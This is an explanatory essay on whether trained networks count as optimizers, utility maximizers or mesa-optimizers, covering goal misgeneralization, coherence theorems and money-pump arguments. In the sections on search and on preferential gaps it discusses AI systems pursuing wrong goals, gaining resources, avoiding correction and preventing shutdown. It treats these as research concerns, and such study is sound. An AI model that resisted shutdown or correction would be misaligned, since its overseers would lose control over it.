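# Optimizer, utility maximizer and mesa-optimizer as descriptions of trained networks

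## How networks are trained and what the three descriptions claim

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers run a training procedure that sets the weights, rather than choosing them by hand, and they can usually say what they trained the network to do but know much less about how it does it.

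Researchers who worry about advanced AI have borrowed terms from computer science and economics to call trained networks optimizers, expected-utility maximizers (systems that choose as if they always pick the option with the highest probability-weighted value) and mesa-optimizers (trained networks that run their own optimization process). These are different claims, and some of the disagreement over whether the terms apply comes from treating them as the same claim.

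### Loss, reward and policy

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs to explain training. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three per pixel, and the network must be a function that maps them to 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. The engineer chooses the general form of this function, and training tunes its weights to make a second function, the loss, small. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels on a set of training pictures. The engineer holds back other pictures to test the network, because it could get every training picture right by memorizing them.

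The standard way to tune the weights is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, a network with a single weight *w* might multiply its input by *w* and be trained to answer 6 for an input of 2. Starting from *w* = 1, it answers 2, and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error at that point is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.8, to 1.8. The answer becomes 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. After enough repetitions, *w* settles near 3. Training a real network repeats this procedure with millions to billions of weights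 and massive datasets, as the review *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) describes.

Reinforcement learning can train a network on tasks that have no correct label for each step. The network acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did. Training then raises the expected total reward, typically by shifting the weights so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more probable. This changes the network's policy, the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write the policy as π_θ(*a* | *s*), the probability that an agent with weights θ takes action *a* in situation *s*. A language model also has a policy, in which the situation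 is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the loss or reward the base objective. They point out that the base objective shapes the network's weights during training, but once training has finished, the weights produce the behaviour and the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective.

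### Why training leaves new situations open

A loss or reward scores a network only on the situations that come up in training. Two networks can behave the same way in all of those situations and differently in others. This matters under distribution shift, when the situations a network encounters later differ from those in training.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training set-up underspecified when it could produce many different networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They tested systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. Networks that did equally well on ordinary test data performed differently on tests designed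 to probe other conditions.

In a more controlled case, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Under one possible rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under another, the parentheses must also nest properly. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the two fitted the training data equally well. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. When tested on strings with equal counts but improper nesting, some networks accepted nearly all of them and others rejected most. A few did neither and went by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, a cruder rule that they did not rely on for familiar strings. Networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule. With two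 or three layers, the outcome depended on training settings and the random seed.

When several functions fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to arrive at some functions rather than others.

The same thing happens with policies. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved it to random places, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the upper right corner. The training reward was correct, but the agent could earn just as much of it by going to the corner as by going to the cheese.

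### Four claims about a network in a maze

Suppose engineers reward a network for reaching the exit of a maze, and it now reaches the exit. If someone says the network "optimizes for the exit", they could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | Training selected the weights for scoring well | The history of the training run |
| Describable | The network's choices maximize some objective | A record of its choices |
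| Steering | It reliably reaches one outcome across varied situations | Trials in altered mazes |
| Searching | It generates candidate plans, scores them by an objective it represents, and picks the best | Inspection of the computation inside |

A network can be optimized without being describable in any useful way. Suppose the engineers stopped training early. The network does better than it did at the start, but in many mazes it shuffles back and forth between two squares, and no objective of the form "reach this square in as few steps as possible" fits those moves. If objectives could take any form, every system would maximize one, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, because some objective gives 1 for whatever the system in fact does and 0 for everything else. Even a bottle cap maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Calling a network describable is therefore informative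 only with a limit on which objectives count.

Suppose a network has memorized the turns of a single maze. Every move it makes there brings it closer to the exit, so an observer who had only the record of those moves could accurately describe it as minimizing its distance to the exit. But if a wall is moved into its path, the network walks into it, because it is repeating memorized turns and not steering toward the exit.

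A network could also steer without searching. For example, it could learn to follow the wall on its right-hand side, which leads from the entrance to the exit in any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. This rule is a learned heuristic that maps the nearby walls and the current heading to a move, without ever comparing routes. (The network walks the same path that depth-first search, a standard computer algorithm, would trace, but it explores by physically moving through the maze.) If the network starts beside a block of wall that is detached from the boundary, it will circle the block forever, so a claim about steering should always state the range of situations in which it holds.

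A searching network would instead extend possible routes internally from its current square, check which of them end at the square it represents as the exit, and output the first move of the shortest one that does. The target it represents may be the wrong one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger described small training mazes with a green arrow at the end of each. A network trained on them might look for the end of the maze or for the arrow, and nobody could tell which until it was tested on a larger maze with the arrow in the middle.

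The three claims can't be ranked so that each implies the ones below it. For example, a network that searches with a poor internal map will choose bad routes and fail to steer. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a network enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such objectives.

Real networks also fall between the cases. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The mouse sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, and it went to the cheese more often when the cheese was near. Of 128 channels (grids of internal values) about halfway through the network, eleven tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values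 in those eleven channels with values from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere, the most probable move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting a single value by hand was often enough to send the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. This is good evidence that the network represents a target and that the representation affects its moves, but it doesn't show whether the network compares routes to that target.

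The distinction between heuristics and search can also be unclear. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying mesa optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second per move. The grandmaster has no time to work through a tree of variations, but years of doing so have shaped their snap judgement.

### Which word makes which claim

Calling a network an "optimizer" in the strict 2019 sense means claiming that it searches. In ordinary machine-learning usage, however, "optimizer" means the training algorithm, which is gradient descent or a variant of it. That algorithm searches through possible weights, but this doesn't show whether the network it produces also searches.

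To call a network a mesa-optimizer is to claim both that it searches and that training produced it. A chess program whose programmers wrote its search routine is an optimizer, but that routine does not make it a mesa-optimizer.

Calling a system an "expected-utility maximizer", in the strict sense, makes only a version of the describable claim. One utility function must fit all the system's choices under uncertainty, which is a real constraint, but nothing inside the system has to calculate utilities. None of the three terms, taken strictly, includes the steering claim, although steering is perhaps the closest of the four claims to what people ordinarily mean by having a goal.

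### What depends on the difference

The claim that a network searches supports predictions that the weaker claims do not. If a system ranks plans by how well they serve an objective, it can choose a plan that nobody saw in training. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues worry that a system could take extreme actions outside its intended scope. Most objectives are easier to achieve with money, computing power and access, and harder to achieve once the system has been switched off. A capable search over real-world plans would therefore tend to find ones that gain resources and avoid correction. Langosco and colleagues also warn that a system competently pursuing the wrong goal may seek power or prevent its operators from shutting it down. More hopefully, if the network represents its objective, researchers can try to find it and perhaps edit it.

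Search alone is not enough to make a network resist people. A network that plans over four moves in a grid has no plans for resistance among its options. To resist, a network would need such plans among its options, a model of the world good enough to foresee their results, and an objective that extends beyond its current task. The search-based description does at least identify a mechanism for this behaviour. A network's being optimized, or being describable as maximizing something, gives no reason to expect it, since both are also true of the bottle cap.

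In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) object that the usual account of a power-seeking system assumes it remains a coherent optimizer over a long series of actions. They argue that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning and have to be trained further to become them. They divided the errors of several 2025 models into a part that was consistent from run to run and a part that varied, and found that the varying share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is evidence against the models reliably steering towards a wrong goal, at least on those tasks, but it does not show what kind of computation produced the errors.

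### Structural and behavioural definitions

A structural, or mechanistic, definition classifies a system by the algorithm that runs inside it, while a behavioural definition classifies it by what it does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a behavioural definition that scores how directed a mouse is towards cheese by how well the hypothesis "it is maximizing its chance of cheese" predicts its moves. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the single best step scores highest.

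On AXRP, Hubinger defended defining optimizers by their internal structure, drawing on the underdetermination described above. A network with an internal objective and a network with a bundle of heuristics can behave identically in training and then generalize differently. Inductive biases determine which of the two training produces, and they act on the network's internals, so anyone who wants to estimate how often training produces optimizers has to know what an optimizer looks like inside. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers understand behaviour far better than internals, so behavioural predictions might be easier to make. Hubinger agreed that selection is mostly on behaviour but held that behaviour in training cannot distinguish the two networks. One example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2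 at a professional level. It behaved as if it aimed to win, but Hubinger guessed that it ran mostly on heuristics, with little search and no very coherent objective inside.

Behavioural and structural definitions both have problems. Arghal and colleagues note that a behavioural test can mistake a lack of skill for the lack of a goal, and that a system with the wrong goal may behave well when doing so is useful to it. Rajcic and Søgaard add the case of a maze with no cheese in it, where every path is equally good and a random walk therefore counts as optimal. Structural definitions avoid these problems only if someone can interpret the system's internals. Even then, Rajcic and Søgaard argue, there may be no fact about what separates one goal from a slightly more specific one.

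Arghal and colleagues used both approaches on a language model that moved through text-based grids towards a goal square. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. The researchers also decoded some of its upcoming moves from its internal activity, along with a rough map that gave approximate positions for the agent and the goal. The model's actions broadly agreed with that map. These results narrow the range of explanations considerably, but they don't establish that the model searches, which would require finding alternatives that it considered and rejected.

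## Utility maximizer: what the coherence theorems prove

Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will always pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. Starting with a cherry, it pays a cent to swap the cherry for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a cherry. It ends with a cherry again and three cents less. The trader has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Here, the alternative was to refuse the trades and keep both the cherry and the money. Philosophers call a series of offers that produces this result a money pump.

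No utility function fits these preferences. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. The apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple, which is impossible.

Preferences like these can arise from ordinary tastes. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson describes someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But this person can taste the difference between one lump and three, and likes three better. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

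The coherence argument generalizes from such cases to the prediction that capable AI systems will avoid dominated strategies and will therefore be expected-utility maximizers.

### The argument and its premises

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a 2007 talk published by Self-Aware Systems. He argued that a system that can improve itself will try to remove the weaknesses that make it lose resources, and that this process will turn it into the rational agent of economics, whether it started as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover. In a later talk, *The Basic AI Drives*, he named the theorem behind this claim. According to the theorem, an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, using some utility function and probabilities that it updates correctly on new evidence. Otherwise it is open to exploitation, which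 means losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the fullest informal case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of 3 apples. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges fits all three trades, and Yudkowsky connects this inconsistency to her loss.

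Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. An agent that is not an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be expected-utility maximizers.

The conclusion applies only to the agent's observable choices. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who funds every measure that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every measure that costs more than $600,000, when no available measure falls in between. The administrator may find it repugnant to put a price on a life and may never think of one, but the choices are equally consistent with a price of $510,000 or $590,000.

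Yudkowsky also softens the second premise. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very capable machine might waste resources somewhere. But if people cannot find the waste, they may as well model the machine as coherent.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known result behind the argument comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose an apple has a utility of 1 for someone, an orange 2 and each plum 0.5. A coin flip that gives one orange on heads and three plums on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so this person should give up an apple for it.

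Write X ≻ Y when the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y when it likes X at least as much as Y. Write pX + (1−p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equals.
- **Transitivity.** If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Rankings carry over along a chain.
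- **Independence.** If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p above 0 and below 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, does not change which side the agent prefers.
- **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y. No outcome is so bad that the agent refuses every risk of it, however small.

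An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Doubling every utility, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the choices unchanged, so the numbers have meaning only relative to one another.

Mathematicians call this a representation theorem. It identifies which patterns of preference fit the expected-utility formula, and does not involve trades, losses or exploitation. To get from the theorem to the first premise, one must also show that breaking any one of the axioms leaves an agent liable to pursue a dominated strategy.

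Yudkowsky tries to do this for independence, using a version of a famous experiment. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a coin flip in front of it, where heads means getting nothing. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), and the second requires the reverse. To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that is set to the $1 million option. Before the coin flip, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the person pays another penny to move it back.

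Someone who foresaw the second payment could refuse to make the first, so this pump works only on people who don't plan ahead. Philosophers therefore try to build pumps that work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance.

### Thornley's objection to the first premise

In February 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes the first premise. Thornley examined the results that AI safety writers had cited to support that premise. These were the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the following.

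| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not give the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy certain axioms; the probabilities come out of the preferences | It has no connection to dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | A further representation theorem of the same type | It has no connection to dominated strategies |
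| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | They restrict beliefs and leave preferences free |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

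A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails, and is offered 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in exchange for one apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept and lose a fifth of an apple however the coin lands. They lose because their probabilities add up to 130%, and they would lose regardless of how they valued apples compared with oranges.

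The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links expected utility to dominated strategies. Yudkowsky calls it the real argument, and concedes in a footnote that the demonstrations in his essay are only intuitive reasons to think that a coherence theorem ought to exist. But the theorem doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern result from a lack of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, the derivation leaves out completeness and continuity. *AI prediction case study 5*, an earlier critique of Omohundro, accepted the supposed theorem as proof that any decision process other than expected-utility maximization is exploitable. It objected that the theorem does not imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer, since real agents can only be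 approximately rational.

### Why completeness is not free

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that this requirement is not trivial, even though an agent facing two options has to do something. Indifference is only one of two ways to lack a preference, and adding a small bonus to one option shows which applies.

An agent that is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills will strictly prefer the first pot once someone adds a dollar to it. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also prefer neither, but still prefer neither after someone adds a dollar to the egg. In that case the agent has a preferential gap, meaning that it does not like either item at least as much as the other. It may still pick one if it has to, perhaps by flipping a coin, but the pick does not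 show that it values them equally. A large enough bonus might close the gap, although the definition does not require this.

An agent with even one gap in its preferences violates the completeness axiom, so it is not an expected-utility maximizer. The first premise therefore needs an argument that agents with gaps are liable to lose out.

### The two-step trade

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest such argument in 1997. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent strictly prefers A to A−, but it has a gap between A and B, and another between A− and B. It starts with A and knows that two offers are coming:

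1. It may swap A for B.
2. If it has swapped, it may then swap B for A−.

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it might make both. It would then still have the egg but have lost a dollar it could have kept. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would refuse the second swap. It would strictly prefer B to A−, since B is as good as A and A is better than A−.

The agent with gaps might do this, but it doesn't have to. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option strictly worse than one they turned down earlier. An agent that has swapped A for B has turned down A, so it refuses A−, which is strictly worse than A, and keeps B. It can end up with A or B, and neither outcome is dominated.

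The rule limits the agent's choices based on what it remembers, but its preferences remain incomplete. If the same agent were offered A− or B without ever having had A, it could take either, and adding a dollar to one of them might not change that.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance, and that it can work out what it would do later. Suppose it can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. It moves on only if at least one of them is not strictly worse than A. If B is strictly worse than A, the rule excludes B and the agent must choose C. That would go against its preferences only if C were strictly worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be strictly worse than A, and the agent would have taken A instead of moving on.

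An agent may not know the offers in advance, but Thornley replies that surprises can hurt any agent. An agent with complete preferences might pass up A because it expects a choice between A− and something better than A. If the real choice turns out to be between A− and something worse, the agent loses out because its forecast was wrong.

One reader found a case that the original rule gets wrong. Suppose an agent turns down X for a gamble that is better on average, and the gamble comes out badly. Someone then offers a slightly worse version of X, which is still better than what the agent now has. The rule forbids the agent from taking it, which seems absurd. Thornley amended the rule so that it applies only when no uncertainty has been resolved between the two choices.

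### Is it only a dispute about the word "theorem"?

Several readers objected that the post defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the others are real theorems that plainly have something to do with coherence. One reader compared the title to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Yudkowsky defines the term more loosely, as a theorem that an agent has some particular coherence property if it is not defeating its own purposes in some particular sense.

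Thornley answered that the name does not matter, because coherence theorems do not exist on a narrow definition, and on a broad one they exist but do not support the first premise. Some readers also objected that nobody had ever claimed that advanced systems would be perfectly coherent. Thornley replied that the post's target is a much weaker claim, that every agent that is not an expected-utility maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. The agent with the egg and the album is a counterexample to that claim, and I think the reply succeeds.

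Yudkowsky tried in the comments to supply the missing theorem. He argued that preferences must be transitive because an agent with cyclic preferences loses three pennies, as the fruit trader did. He argued that they must also be complete because, when an agent cannot compare two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, and the agent has no grounds to object. He relied on the complete class theorem for the rest of the proof. Thornley objected that an agent that follows the rule does have grounds to object to the swap. He also argued that the three-penny pump rules out only cycles, whereas transitivity also rules out preferring A to B and B to C while having a gap between A and C.

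Another reader then constructed a money pump for that last case. An agent with no preference between A and C picks C, then pays a penny to trade up to B and another to trade up to A. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would see that picking C amounts to picking A minus two pennies, and would take A at once. But Thornley conceded that advanced artificial agents may not know in advance what they will be offered, so there may be reason to expect them to have transitive preferences.

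### Gustafsson's stronger money pump

Chang's pump permits a loss without forcing one. Gustafsson argues for a pump that does force it, using the principle that only the options an agent can still reach affect whether its choice is irrational. At the second step of the trade, the agent can reach only A− and B and has no preference between them, so taking A− cannot be irrational. But the two swaps together are irrational, and an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, so the first swap must be the mistake. Gustafsson concludes that an agent must take A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B, and uses this requirement to construct the forcing pump.

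Thornley's rule breaks the principle because it makes the second choice depend on what the agent turned down. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan even when one now prefers something else. But the book is about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is meant to predict what AI systems will do. Anyone using the money pump to make that prediction would have to show that advanced systems will ignore the options they have passed up. Thornley sees little reason to expect this, since remembering those options lets an agent keep all its preferences and protects it from loss.

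The rest of the book's case also depends on completeness because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it.

### Would a capable system close its own gaps?

In a 2019 post called "Why Subagents?", the AI researcher John Wentworth had already suggested that a system with incomplete preferences need not lose anything. Wentworth imagined an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. Such an agent behaves like a committee whose members have different utility functions and can each veto a trade.

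The veto protects the agent in Chang's case by blocking the first swap. But suppose the second offer is A+, the egg plus a dollar, instead of A−. Without the veto, the agent could swap A for B and then B for A+, which it strictly prefers to A. With the veto, the agent keeps A and misses a sure gain.

Wentworth later withdrew the earlier claim. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that a system with gaps in its preferences can make them more complete by signing a contract with itself, committing in advance or modifying itself, and that it will then do strictly better even by its original preferences. In the example, the committee members could agree to allow the first swap on condition that the second follows, which leaves them all better off. If this is right, a capable system will tend to remove the gaps in its preferences.

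The example shows that the veto is a bad rule, but other rules for agents with gaps may do better. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers one, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent discards any available plan that leads to something strictly worse than another plan would, and picks freely among the rest. At each later step it also avoids plans that were dominated earlier. In the A+ example, it discards the plan of keeping A and ends up with B or A+. Petersen proves that agents following this rule neither accept sure losses nor pass up sure gains, whether outcomes are certain or uncertain. In place of full transitivity, the proofs require only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference.

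For agents that know what choices they face, this answers the claim that gaps in their preferences must leave them worse off, but it leaves open whether the gaps make any lasting difference to behaviour. After enough choices, an agent that avoids everything worse than its past options might act just like one with complete preferences, and Thornley concedes that a sufficiently wide variety of past decisions would have this effect. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it is limited. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water may set off towards the hay. Anyone can then predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen also considers agents that discover new options along the way. If the options fall into groups such that the agent can compare any two within a group but none across groups,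 he proves that, however many choices the agent has made, it can still choose arbitrarily among at least one option from each group.

Wentworth was not persuaded, because he worried that a system following Petersen's rule might still resist shutdown. Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that do not resist being switched off. A system with complete preferences is neutral about when it is shut down only if it values earlier and later shutdown exactly equally, and the slightest change would give it a preference. A preferential gap would survive small changes. But on Wentworth's reading, a system that follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. Among the plans it finds acceptable at the start, it might pick one in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then actively prevent anyone from pressing it.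 Petersen's theorems do not remove this worry, because they concern which plans the system may choose, not what it does after choosing.

### Gambles between options the agent cannot compare

Gaps also cause problems when agents compare gambles. A natural-looking principle is to prefer one gamble to another if the first gives a strictly better result in some circumstances and never a strictly worse one. Let B− and B+ be slightly worse and slightly better versions of the album, and suppose the agent has a gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album.

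One coin flip gives B− on heads and A+ on tails. The agent prefers B to B− and has no preference between B and A+, so by the principle it prefers B to the flip. It also prefers the flip to A, because it has no preference between B− and A but prefers A+ to A. By the same reasoning, it prefers A to a second flip that gives A− on heads and B+ on tails, and it prefers that flip to B. The agent therefore prefers B to the first flip, the first flip to A, A to the second flip, and the second flip to B, which is a cycle like the fruit trader's.

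An agent with gaps in its preferences therefore has to give up the principle or restrict it. It could, for example, prefer one gamble to another only when every utility function compatible with its preferences ranks that gamble higher. Philosophers are still working on what should replace such principles. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines a related principle, on which an agent can be required to prefer one gamble to another because of the chances each gives of good outcomes.

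### Will advanced systems avoid exploitation?

The argument depends on both premises. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects both as they stand.

On the first premise, Bales concentrates on continuity, for which nobody has found a true money pump. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and will pay the same to avoid a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so the loss is not guaranteed, though paying may look foolish. A system that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would behave this way, and Bales sees no clear reason why capable systems would have to avoid doing so.

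The usual argument for the second premise is that developers, market competition and AI systems themselves will push strongly toward making AI competent, and that being exploitable is a form of incompetence. Bales points out that competition has not made companies unexploitable. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have a consistent ranking, yet majority voting gives the board the same cyclic preferences as the fruit trader. Many successful companies decide by majority vote anyway, presumably because the risk of exploitation seldom matters or the benefits outweigh it.

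Immunity to money pumps also has limited value. A weakness does harm only if someone knows about it and is willing and able to exploit it, and an adversary who cannot run a money pump can still lie, threaten or trade on better information. Maximizing expected utility exactly over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, and effort spent on consistency could have gone elsewhere, such as into understanding financial markets better. A system with cyclic preferences might also prefer not to have a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A, and its successor prefers A to C, the successor will spend resources to get what the original system regards as the worse option.

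Bales concludes that the pressure is limited, but that it should push AI systems to approximate expected-utility maximizers more closely than they otherwise would, especially in situations that they often face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Bales adds that even this prediction has little content unless we restrict which utility functions count.

### Which premise each side disputes

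Thornley and Petersen reject the first premise because of completeness. Yudkowsky defends it, and has asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, does not look like an expected-utility maximizer and is not dominated. Thornley's example is the agent with options A, A− and B, made as powerful as one likes. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that only an agent's behaviour counts, and that this agent will come to look as if its preferences are complete. Wentworth and Lorell hold that gaps in preferences put an agent at a disadvantage and that capable systems will remove them. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model behaviour, but rejects the first premise because of continuity and the second because it is too strong.

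Thornley's post disputes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It argues against the idea that if developers built a powerful agent with incomplete preferences, the threat of money pumps would later turn it into an expected-utility maximizer. One reader made a different argument, that expected-utility maximizers may be a simple and natural kind of agent, so people who try to build the most powerful system they can will probably end up with something close to one. Thornley agreed that this could well be right.

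## Does maximizing a utility function make a system goal-directed?

If the coherence argument succeeded completely, every sufficiently advanced AI system would be an expected-utility maximizer. People who use the argument to warn about AI also want to conclude that these systems will pursue goals and work against anyone who gets in the way. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that this does not follow, because every system maximizes some utility function, including systems that pursue no goals.

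Shah left the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes Shah to mean roughly behavior that looks goal-directed to people, such as acting similarly across situations and gathering resources.

### A utility function for every policy

Let a history be everything a system has observed and done so far. For any policy, define a utility function that gives a value to each action *a* after each history *h*:

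U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The system's policy has a utility of 1 at every step, and no policy can have a higher one, so the system maximizes U.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Its motors could be wired to a random number generator that makes it twitch either its left arm or its right arm at each step. The generator would start from a fixed seed and produce left, right, right, regardless of what the robot had done before.

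| Step | History so far | What the robot does | U of twitching left | U of twitching right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Left | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Left | Right | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Left, right | Right | 0 | 1 |

The robot scores 3. Eight sequences of twitches are possible, and the other seven score less. For example, left-left-right scores 2, and right-left-left scores 0. If the generator were truly random, one could count each number as something the robot observes before it twitches, and the construction would still work.

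Nothing inside the robot calculates U. Knowing that the robot maximizes U doesn't help anyone predict its next twitch either, because they would already have to know the twitch to write U down.

A highly intelligent robot that tried to twitch as often as possible might guard against breakdowns and gather resources so that it could go on twitching, and Shah agrees that it would be a threat. The random robot does neither. If it breaks down at the third step, the utility function that fits its behaviour is one that assigns 1 to breaking down at the third step.

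The construction needs a small change for systems whose actions can end the run early. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper containing the same construction pointed out that such a system might gain by departing from its policy once. Suppose the robot's first left twitch pulls out its power cable. The robot scores 1 and stops if it follows its policy. If it twitches right instead, it scores 0 at the first step but can follow the policy for two more, for a total of 2, so the policy no longer maximizes U. Giving the system 0 at every step after it departs from the policy fixes this. Shah replied that the original argument had assumed a run that never ends, where either version works.

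Another of Shah's examples is an agent that always chooses the option labelled "A". It is hard to see how a trader could exploit it, since it doesn't seem to have any preferences. Neither system may seem intelligent, but Shah sees no reason in principle why a system could not contain an excellent model of the world, and know how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, without that model ever affecting what it does. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems, not a consequence of the coherence theorems.

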